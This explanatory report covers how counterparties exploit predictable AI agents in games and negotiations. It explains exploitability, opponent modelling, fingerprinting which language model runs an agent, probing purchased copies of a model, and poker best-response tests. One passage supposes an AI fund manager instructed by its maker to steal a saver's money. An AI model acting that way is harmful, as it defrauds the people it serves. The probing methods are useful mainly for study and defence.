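# How counterparties exploit predictable behaviour in AI agents

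## What it means to exploit an agent's habits

In game theory, exploiting an opponent means profiting from a regularity in how that opponent plays. A poker player who bluffs too often loses money to anyone who notices and calls more. AI agents, programs that play, bargain or trade on someone's behalf, also have regularities. The counterparty, the person or program on the other side, can learn them and choose actions that do well against that particular agent. This report calls the exploited agent the target agent; much of the technical literature calls it the victim. Most of the theory was developed for board games and poker, but firms have begun to use such agents in real negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses software from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

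### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy, or strategy, is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation it could face. The rule is often partly random. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is "roll a die, then play rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4, and scissors otherwise". Even someone who knows the die-rolling policy cannot predict the next move.

A game is zero-sum when whatever one side wins, the other side loses. Rock-paper-scissors, Go and two-player poker are all zero-sum. A sale is not, because the buyer and seller can both gain.

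A best response to a policy is whichever policy earns the most against it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) uses this idea to define a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies, one per player, where each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time. If one player mixes the moves unevenly, the other has a best reply that can itself be countered, so at least one player always has a reason to change.

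Two-player zero-sum games are unusual in that equilibrium play guarantees each player a certain average payoff, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved that each player has a policy with this guarantee and that no policy guarantees more. That payoff is the value of the game to that player. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same expected payoff, so the value is a single number, as the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) set out. Rock-paper-scissors has value zero. A game that favours the side moving first has a positive value for that side and an equally negative one for the other.

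Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it as the most an opponent can win against the policy, minus the value of the game to that opponent:

exploitability(π) = [max over π′ of u(π′, π)] − v

In this formula, π is the target's policy, π′ is any policy the opponent might play, u(π′, π) is the opponent's average winnings, and v is the value of the game to the opponent. Subtracting v removes what the opponent could have won anyway, for instance by having the better seat. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability.

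### A biased rock-paper-scissors player

Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with one unit at stake each round. A counterparty who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Always playing rock breaks even (30% wins, 30% losses), and always playing scissors loses 0.1. Mixing the three moves only averages these results, so no counterparty can average more than 0.1. Since the value of the game is zero, the agent's exploitability is 0.1.

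A counterparty who plays the equilibrium instead earns nothing from the bias, because every policy, good or bad, breaks even against an even mix. Equilibrium play is safe, but it gives up the profit available from a flawed opponent, which is why counterparties try to exploit the bias.

The exploiter makes extra profit but exposes itself to exploitation. Always playing paper loses every round to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the agent it exploits. There is separate research on how much of that exposure is worth accepting.

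Exploitability is also a worst case over all conceivable opponents, so it can fail to separate strong agents from weak ones. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much better player. The paper proposes measuring how hard the winning reply is to learn, for example by how much training an opponent needs. The method fixes the target's policy and treats the target as part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary learning problem for one player. Large games require some approximation of this sort. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has around 10^160 decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. The trained opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability,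 since a better opponent might win more.

### When both sides can gain

None of this carries over directly to bargaining. Games that are not zero-sum typically have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, as *A-PSRO* (2023) notes, so there is no single value v to subtract. A player can still calculate its security level, the payoff it can guarantee against the most hostile opponent. But in a negotiation the other side can always refuse to deal, so the player can guarantee only what it would get without a deal. An agent that gives up nearly all the gains from a deal still gets at least that much.

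Exploitation can be measured by how a deal divides the surplus between the two sides. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players divide 100 units. Each bears a private cost of 30 if they agree, and both get nothing if they do not. A player's surplus is its share minus its cost, so an even split leaves each with 20. If the target accepts 35 units, its surplus is 5 and the counterparty's is 35. If it accepts 25, the counterparty gains 45 and the target loses 5, so the target would have done better to leave. The joint surplus is 40 in every case.

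A counterparty can hurt an agent by leaving it a small share of a worthwhile deal or by getting it to accept a deal that is worse than none. The reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal, separates the two cases. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiating agents, scores these failures separately. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, it measures what fraction of the gap the agent captures. When no price suits both parties, it measures how often the agent agrees to a deal anyway. Counting deals alone hides both problems. The leading models tested nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much they got out of it.

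Lost surplus has to be measured against a baseline. An even split is a conventional baseline with no special standing in theory. Liang and Xu compare their agents with the equilibrium of a particular bargaining model, which is more principled but only as good as the model. The comparison Wang and colleagues use is probably the most informative for exploitation. They match the same target with a counterparty before and after that counterparty has adapted to it, which isolates the effect of the targeting.

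We can identify a deal that is worse than no deal without such a benchmark, and agents do sometimes accept one. In 9,840 negotiations between language models (the systems behind chatbots), Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models ended up with a contract that lost money for one party 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the most capable ones. None of the agents had trained to exploit another, so the 19.2% suggests an opportunity for a counterparty but doesn't measure how much one could take. The same experiments show why a poor result for the target doesn't prove that the counterparty profited. The agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and under the study's assumptions about the cost of delay, this destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available surplus, which neither side received.

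Being predictable can even be profitable. Kovařík and colleagues describe a saver, Alice, who could entrust $100,000 to an AI manager. If the manager is honest, the two sides share a profit of $50,000. If its maker has instructed it to steal, she loses everything, and since she cannot tell which it is, she stays away. If she can spend $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she checks five times out of six, the AI cheats only 7% of the time, and the expected gains are $16,250 for Alice and $25,000 for the maker. In zero-sum games, by contrast, they prove that such a test benefits only the side running it. So being predictable is simply a weakness in a zero-sum game like poker, while in commerce its effect depends on whether the other party uses the knowledge to trust the agent or to exploit it.

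### Exploitation and superior skill

An opponent exploits an agent by using something specific to how that agent plays, which is different from being the better player. A grandmaster who has never seen a chess novice play will beat the novice through skill alone. The usual sign of exploitation is non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If only skill mattered, the three could be ranked in order, so a cycle suggests that A has found something specific to B.

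Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) apply this test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional, and it beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. They would hesitate to describe merely training a stronger Go player as an attack.

The biased rock-paper-scissors agent is also part of a cycle. Always-paper beats it by 0.1 a round, it beats always-scissors by 0.1, and always-scissors beats always-paper every time. But cycles are easy to find in rock-paper-scissors, where players hardly differ in skill. They are also common in richer games, because players of similar strength often have lopsided records against each other when their styles clash, as Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues note in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They argue that such cycles become rarer towards the top of a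 game. Data from human chess fit this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycling at ratings between 1300 and 1700, well below master level. A cycle among middling players is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, but a cycle that runs from a superhuman program down to an amateur is hard to explain by style.

The test can also miss cases. A strong poker professional who studies a weak opponent and adjusts is exploiting that opponent, but would have won anyway, and no cycle appears. The better check here is again to compare results before and after, measuring how much more the counterparty wins once it has adapted to this particular target.

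### Why deployed AI agents are predictable

People have habits too. What sets AI agents apart is how little stands in the way of someone who wants to study them.

Developers rarely retrain a model while it is in use, because continual updates are costly and complex. Most agents built on language models therefore run with frozen parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and their policies stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that such an agent is stateless and cannot learn from its own experience on the job. The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) similarly says that an agent that works out a difficult request today "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow". Both works propose an external memory as the solution and so have reason to emphasise the problem, but the basic fact is not in dispute. An agent without memory cannot notice that the same counterparty has come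 back with the same trick, while the counterparty can keep notes.

AI agents can also be copied, so a counterparty who obtains a copy can run it privately as often as it likes to see how it reacts, which no one can do with a human negotiator. However, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that an agent can use randomness that the simulator cannot predict, in which case repeated runs reveal the agent's probabilities but not its next move. In a zero-sum game, knowing those probabilities gives the counterparty no advantage if they are the equilibrium ones.

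Language models are bad at this kind of randomness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. He raised the first player's prize for one of the two matches, up to eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each option half the time, because this keeps the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes have not changed. Instead, the models chose the option with the larger prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies. An opponent who expects this and always chooses the other option earns at least 1.95 times the base prize per round, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium. In many of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the correct mix but then argued for a single choice.

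Giving the models a random-number tool only partly helped. When Foster told them which probabilities to use, the tool cut their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, but some models rarely used it when they chose their own strategy. He then used half of each model's answers to choose the best fixed reply to that model, and tested the reply on the other half. The reply still earned about 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but its gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna was indistinguishable from zero. The gains are modest and come from a simplified game, and Foster did not test opponents that learn as they play.

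What a counterparty learns about one copy of a model may also hold for other copies. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another copy of the same model. The copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. Foster argues that experience against one firm's agent could help an opponent exploit other firms that use the same model, and that learning a model's weaknesses becomes more valuable as the model is more widely used. He limits this claim to agents running under comparable prompts and settings, and leaves open whether the biases persist across deployments. The knowledge may also become outdated when the developer replaces the model.

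## How a counterparty learns an agent's tendencies

To exploit an agent, a counterparty needs an opponent model, which is an estimate of how the agent will act that is good enough to pick a profitable reply. How hard it is to build one depends mainly on what the counterparty can observe.

### From live play to a private copy

With the weakest access, the counterparty sees only how the agent behaves in their own dealings. Every test then carries a risk. To find out whether an agent would sell at $70, a buyer has to offer $70, and an offer that is too low may end the talks. The counterparty also can't always see what the agent's action was based on. When a poker player folds, for example, the opponent doesn't see the cards.

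A counterparty can avoid the risk of live testing by studying transcripts of the agent's past dealings. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, studied records of 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors that people and language models had played against simple bots. They used an automated search to write short programs that predicted each player's next move from the moves so far, and these fitted the records better than an established model from behavioural game theory. But records cover only the situations that came up, and an exploiter often wants to steer the agent into new ones. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an imitation of the target alongside the attacking policy, so that each new tactic adds examples of how the target reacts. This requires fresh contact with the target, which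 brings back the risk of live testing.

Both problems disappear if the counterparty has gray-box access, meaning it can run a copy of the agent on chosen inputs but can't see the agent's weights. The counterparty can put the copy in any situation, make an offer, note the reply, then reset the copy and try a different offer. It can't do this with a live agent, because the first offer has already changed the negotiation. If the agent is built on a commercial language model, anyone can get something close to gray-box access by paying to use the same model.

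The cost of probing an agent normally protects it, because a flaw worth $50 isn't worth finding if the search loses $500 in bad deals. But a counterparty that buys access to the same model pays only to run it. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026), a study of how to recognise the model behind an agent, estimates that 1,500 short multiple-choice answers from one model cost between $4.50 and $16.90, or about a cent each at most. A simulated negotiation uses far more text, but a failed attempt loses no deal and the target's owner never hears of it.

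The counterparty also pays for the search only once, which supports Foster's point that a widely used model's weaknesses are worth more. A flaw that yields $5 at each of a hundred firms can repay a $400 search that no single firm would justify. In Go, strategies found against one program have also worked to some extent against others. But the purchased model lacks the owner's private instructions, such as the lowest price to accept, and any memory of earlier deals. The counterparty has to guess these and look for flaws that persist whatever the guess.

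### Counting, and how much of it is enough

The simplest opponent model is a table of frequencies: how often the agent folds when facing a raise, say, or accepts less than half. If the agent takes an action with true frequency p, then estimating p to within a margin e at 95% confidence takes about n observations, where

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / e)²

To estimate a frequency near one half to within 8 percentage points with 95% confidence, a counterparty needs about 150 observations (0.25 × 24.5², where 24.5 is 1.96 / 0.08). Halving the margin quadruples the number needed, so a margin of 4 points takes about 600 observations and a margin of 2 points takes about 2,400.

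The smaller a habit is, therefore, the more observations a counterparty needs to find it. The rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time departs from the even mix by under 7 points, and a counterparty needs around 200 rounds to estimate the frequency that closely. If an agent's play is off by only 2 points in each of 50 different situations, measuring all of these habits takes about 120,000 observations, and collecting them takes longer if some of the situations are rare. Together, the small habits might lose the agent only as much as one large habit that shows up within a few dozen rounds. The formula also assumes that the agent's habits don't change while the counterparty is counting.

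Language models can be easy to predict because some of their choices hardly vary. When Yan and colleagues asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red 20 times out of 20 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue 20 times out of 20. From 20 identical answers, a counterparty can infer with 95% confidence that the model picks that colour more than 86% of the time.

### Choosing among known types

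A counterparty needs less data if it has a list of the types of opponent it might face. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each type and adjusts it after every action, according to how likely each type was to act that way. With two types, A and B, the update is a single multiplication:

new odds of A = old odds × (probability of the action under A ÷ probability under B)

Figures from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) show how fast this can go. The study had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After cooperating with an opponent who defected, Anthropic's model cooperated again 62.6% of the time, and Google's Gemini 9.1%. Suppose a counterparty thinks the two equally likely and defects once. If the agent cooperates anyway, the odds that it is Anthropic's model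 rise to about 7 to 1, and if the same thing happens again they reach 47 to 1. (Those models are now old, and the rates came from one particular tournament.)

A counterparty can identify an agent's strategy quickly by choosing from a short list of candidates, but the list may not include the strategy the agent is using. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained classifiers on four textbook strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, and then applied the best classifier to games between language models. Such a classifier must divide its probability among the four strategies even if the agent is using a different one, so the study analyses verdicts with less than 90% confidence separately. The agent may also switch strategies. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the agent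 modelling its opponent infers the opponent's strategy again each round and gives recent rounds more weight.

The same kind of inference can tell a counterparty which model an agent runs on, and so which one to buy. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models to identify themselves, only 8% of the answers were correct. Their method replaces the tests that websites use to screen out bots with questions of taste, like the one about the rainbow. They first asked each model every question about 50 times. They then calculate how probable an agent's answers would be from each model and pick the model with the highest probability. This amounts to Bayesian inference with all 25 models equally likely at the start. Ten answers identified the right model 99.0% of the time. Preparing the test cost about $485.

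Websites can also identify a model without asking it anything, though more slowly. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of 14 models as they browsed Wikipedia and Amazon. Their classifier's average F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions.

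Some of these signatures survive a change in the software around the model better than others. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one browsing tool did little better than chance on another, and they had to train on both to recover a score of 0.74 to 0.81. The questions of taste held up better. Across four popular agent programs, Yan and colleagues identified the model 94.1% of the time from ten answers and 99.7% from thirty. One of those programs warns its model not to trust outside content, which seems to have shifted the answers, and there the test recognised Claude Sonnet 5 from ten answers only 67.1% of the time. A counterparty that finds a habit in a purchased model therefore needs to check that the deployed agent shares it. Neither team exploited the agents it identified. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also notes that fingerprints can mislead, since a provider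 can tune a weaker model to imitate another's.

### Reading a negotiator's offers

In a negotiation, knowing what an agent values and what it would settle for helps a counterparty more than predicting its next move. Researchers in automated negotiation studied this problem long before language models. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, explains that a counterparty that knows which offers an agent would accept can pick the one that suits it best. Agents often keep secret which offers they would accept for this reason. Knowing an agent's deadline also helps a counterparty, because the deadline determines whether stalling will work.

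A counterparty can also estimate an agent's preferences by counting what its offers contain. If a car buyer's offers keep specifying blue, the buyer probably likes blue. To estimate how much each issue matters, *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) splits the offers into successive windows and compares them, assuming that an issue is probably important if demands on it hold steady while others soften. The negotiating program in *ChargingBoul* (2025) updates its counts with every bid it receives and uses them to decide when to concede. Counting suits issues with a few fixed options. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) points out that it is harder with prices, which seldom repeat exactly, so someone first has to define which ones count as similar.

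The Bayesian alternative treats each possible set of preferences as a type. It needs an assumption linking preferences to offers, usually that the agent opens near its ideal deal and gradually concedes. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) builds on a 2008 method of this kind by Hindriks and Tykhonov, using a language model to add evidence from what the other side says. The number of types grows very fast with the number of issues. Ten issues can be ranked by importance in 3.6 million ways, even before counting the agent's preferences within each issue, so large negotiations require approximations. An agent that opens by demanding things it doesn't care about, to trade them away later, violates the assumption about offers and makes the estimate less accurate.

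### Poker programs that learn to model opponents

A program can also learn how to model opponents from experience instead of following a fixed rule. Two recent poker programs do this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Even Leduc has 936 decision situations, so a full table of frequencies would take more than 140,000 observations at 150 for each situation. The opponent's card also often stays hidden.

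*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) deals with this by pooling situations. The program tracks how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five broad contexts, such as when facing a raise. It feeds these rates, along with the visible cards and bets, into a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. In the first stage of training, the program mostly plays an equilibrium policy while learning to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, it learns to shift towards the best response, and it shifts further against more exploitable training opponents.

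The program played 12 new opponents, covering six styles of flawed play at two strengths each, and its winnings were compared with what the equilibrium policy won on the same deals. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds (poker's standard unit of stake) per hand more than the equilibrium policy. Most of that gain came from one "maniac" who raises far too often, against whom the program won 0.821 more. Without the maniac, the average gain was about 0.04. The program did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium policy against an opponent who calls moderately too often and seldom folds, probably because it bluffed too much. It also did 0.050 worse against an equilibrium opponent, who had no habits to exploit.

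*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker program that uses the raw record of each past hand instead of summary statistics. One part of its network condenses each record, and another processes the condensed hands in sequence. The program trained against earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately weak players. Against those weak players, the trained program won 1.10 big blinds per hand with access to the history, and the same program won 0.54 without it. Against 12 weak players it had never met, it won 1.16 with the history and 0.52 without, so it had learned more than how to beat the specific opponents it trained against.

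A network built to use a record of past hands might play badly without one, which would inflate the difference. However, a baseline program built without such a record also won about 0.5 against the training opponents, although it hadn't trained against weak players. The larger doubt is that some opponents were caricatures, such as one that raises 95% of the time, and in Leduc none of them changed how they played. Caen and colleagues' opponents were subtler, since they departed from equilibrium only in situations where the equilibrium mixes actions. This difference in opponents probably explains much of the gap between the two programs' winnings.

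### Accurate models that bring no profit

Caen and colleagues conclude from the over-caller that a program must both model its opponent accurately and find the right counter. Language models have trouble with both steps. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in a hide-and-seek game against programs that keep revising their expectations of the player. In a small test of 54 decisions, the model chose the better action 66.7% of the time unaided and 96.3% when told what its opponent expected. In a separate test, it had to infer those expectations from past rounds, and its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

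Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found nearly the reverse in three smaller open models. They trained a simple statistical tool to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. The best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The results probably differ because these opponents played with fixed frequencies, which a model can learn by counting, while Xie and colleagues' opponents kept adapting.

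Bargaining offers the clearest example of an agent knowing what its counterparty wants without benefiting from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own randomly assigned priorities. In some negotiations the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted, with instructions to use it as leverage and leave the other side just enough to accept. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each deal for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

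Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, while the seller's score fell by 0.044 and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained. Informing only the buyer raised the buyer's score by only 0.016, a negligible amount. When the team repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and left the seller slightly worse off.

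The agents had understood the information. In their written reasoning, they identified the other side's priorities early and, by the middle of the negotiation, mostly correctly. Informed sellers then used this knowledge to move their offers towards what the buyer wanted, but they got little in return. The final price when the seller gave way on the car model or interior was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer did. It depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

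Both models date from 2025, and neither was trained to bargain for profit. A counterparty that tests offers on a copy of the agent and keeps the ones that work could do better, since it doesn't have to turn a profile into a plan. Cosentino and colleagues tried to help with that planning by making both agents name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. The deals were no closer to efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered to change the down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000.

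## Measuring exploitability in poker

Most of the standard ways to measure exploitability come from poker. Poker players win and lose chips, which gives a graded score, whereas a game of chess or Go is only won, lost or drawn. Poker players also hide their cards, so a good player has to mix actions, and a lopsided mix gives information away. From 2006 to 2018, research teams entered programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, so there were strong programs to attack.

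The usual test game is two-player Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. They swap roles every hand. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player with no bet to match can check, which means passing without betting. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

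Researchers measure winnings in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), or thousandths of a big blind per hand, which works for any stakes. Poker players usually count big blinds per 100 hands, and one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in the big blind and 500 mbb in the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives 50 mbb/g as a margin that professionals consider sizable.

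### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three choices and the whole game has about 10^14 decision points. That is just few enough for a computer to work through them all and calculate a best response to the target's fixed policy, along with exactly how much that response wins. The computer starts from the ends of hands, where the cards determine the payoffs. For each pair of cards the exploiter might hold, it averages the payoff over the cards the target might hold, giving more weight to cards that the target is more likely to have played this way. It then moves back one decision, picks the exploiter's most profitable action there, and repeats until it reaches the first bet.

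The calculation doesn't require the value of the game. Whatever the rules give to one seat they take from the other, so the two cancel when the exploiter plays both. Timbers and colleagues therefore compute exploitability as

exploitability = ½ × (best response's winnings in seat 1 + best response's winnings in seat 2)

An exact exploitability score gave researchers a number to improve. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, credit it with several advances in limit hold'em. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved that game, using over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage.

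No-limit hold'em allows any bet up to a player's whole stack of chips, which can mean thousands of choices at a single decision. The time needed to compute a best response grows in proportion to the number of decision points, so the exact method is infeasible with 10^160 of them. The game's size also made it hard to find a good policy, so the competition teams solved a simplified version. They grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, and calculated an approximate equilibrium for that smaller game. During play, their programs matched each real situation to the nearest simplified one. Nobody knew how much this weakened the programs, because the teams could only play them against each other.

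### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling devised local best response, a test that needs little computation. It plays real hands against the target and looks only one action ahead. It starts by treating every pair of cards the target could hold, out of the 1,326 in the deck, as equally likely. Whenever the target acts, the program multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the target takes that action with it. If the target would raise 90% of the time with two aces and 10% of the time with a seven and a two, a raise multiplies the odds of the aces against the seven and two by nine. A counterparty can use the same Bayesian update to identify an opponent's type.

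On its own turn, the program assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. It runs through all the public cards still to come and finds w, its chance of winning against the target's likely hands. Calling is then worth

w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

For each bet size it considers, the program adds up how often the target would fold across its likely hands, which gives f. It also recalculates its chance of winning against the hands that wouldn't fold, w′, which is normally lower than w. A bet that adds b on top of the call is worth

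f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + b)]

The program takes the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero. Suppose the pot holds 4 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the program has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 1.2 big blinds. If a bet of 4 big blinds would make the target fold 60% of the time, and the program would have a 20% chance of winning otherwise, betting is worth 2.4 − 0.64 = 1.76 big blinds, so the program bets.

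These methods require the target's action probabilities for every hand it might hold, which is far more than an opponent at the table sees. A counterparty with gray-box access could estimate them by running its copy of the target in the same situation many times. Lisý and Bowling did something similar against a program that partly randomised how it interpreted bets. They averaged ten samples for each estimate and still won heavily.

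The winnings of local best response, like those of any other opponent, are only a lower bound on exploitability, and the true figure may be much higher. Against a target that calls every bet, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and bet the whole stack of 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It does so in half of all hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, and later cards sometimes reduced that chance. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet, it won 49.

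They then tested four competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. They also tested Full Cards, which keeps all hands separate but considers only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the test on their own program, DeepStack. The table shows the most that local best response won from each target under any setting tried.

| Target | Largest win by local best response (mbb/g) |
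|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,789 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | 2,403 |
| Always folding | 750 |
| DeepStack | None (it lost at least 383) |

Every competition program could lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the grouping of hands, which makes a program play different cards in the same way. Unusual bet sizes were not the main cause, since Slumbot lost 4,020 to an opponent that could only fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, and 522 to one that could only fold or call.

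Folding every hand is still a terrible way to play, because any opponent who keeps raising wins 750 mbb/g. An opponent needed the program's complete probabilities to win 3,000 mbb/g or more from Slumbot or Act1, and people playing without them have won much less. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, a program of the same general kind, by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. Professionals would count that as a crushing win, but it is a small fraction of what local best response won from the programs whose probabilities it had.

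### DeepStack and the limits of the test

DeepStack works out what to do in each situation as it arises, rather than storing a policy for a simplified game. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of later play. It beat 33 professionals by an average of 486 mbb/g over almost 45,000 hands, after a correction for luck. Local best response lost to it under all four settings, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g.

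Exploitability can't fall below zero, so a test that loses money gives no useful bound. For example, local best response lost 536 mbb/g to Full Cards when it used only the bet sizes that Full Cards considers, although a true best response with the same bets would have won 90. With other bet sizes, local best response won 2,403. Moravčík and colleagues tried 56 bet sizes against DeepStack, and they conclude only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. They also prove that DeepStack's method can get arbitrarily close to equilibrium with enough computation and an accurate enough network. But the actual program considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

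By 2020, local best response had also stopped being informative about some programs that took much less computation to train. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained an agent by having it play earlier versions of itself for three days on one server, and local best response lost to it by more than 335 mbb/g. Their proposed standard for evaluating poker programs uses both local best response and an opponent trained against the program being tested.

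### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Timbers and colleagues had developed that idea for games in general. Local best response uses a poker rule of thumb that assumes both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Their method replaces this rule with a search several moves deep and a neural network that learns from play how good each position is. When cards are hidden, the search samples the target's possible cards from the probabilities implied by the target's policy, as local best response does.

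Exploitability can be computed exactly in small games, which gives a figure to check the results against. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, the trained exploiter found 93% of the exploitability of an agent trained by a common learning method. In full-sized hold'em, the targets were simple players with known flaws. Against a player who acts at random, the trained exploiter found 99% of the exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the trained exploiter found 69% and local best response found 99%, because its rule of thumb matches that player's behaviour exactly.

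The method takes a lot of computation. In Leduc, calculating an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning one takes 150 seconds. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day, but an exact best response is infeasible to calculate in games of that size.

Their Go target was a program they had trained with the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing itself. Even without searching ahead, it beat two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go, in every game. The exploiter learned to beat the target however much the target searched, although more searching made the exploit take longer to find. The exploiter held off passing until the board was almost full. The target, whose network predicted a win until the very end, then passed as well, which ended the game. The computer scoring left doomed stones on the board and gave the game to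 the exploiter. The target therefore had a real weakness under the rules used, but human players would have removed those stones and counted a win for the target.

The exploiter did worse in chess, where it beat a version of the target saved after 50,000 training steps but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues believe it never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. When a learned best response fails, the exploiter's training may therefore be the cause.

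Researchers still use the approach. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes training separate opponents against saved versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents won about 1.0 units per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones, so the later versions were harder for this type of opponent to exploit.

### What match results leave out

Most poker results for language models come from matches. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, from a public platform where models play each other. Ten models available in February 2026 each played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against every other model, 900,000 hands in all. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every sequence of cards twice, swapping seats. Within each block of 100 hands, the models could see the full history and both players' cards from every finished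 hand, so they had a good chance to learn each other's habits.

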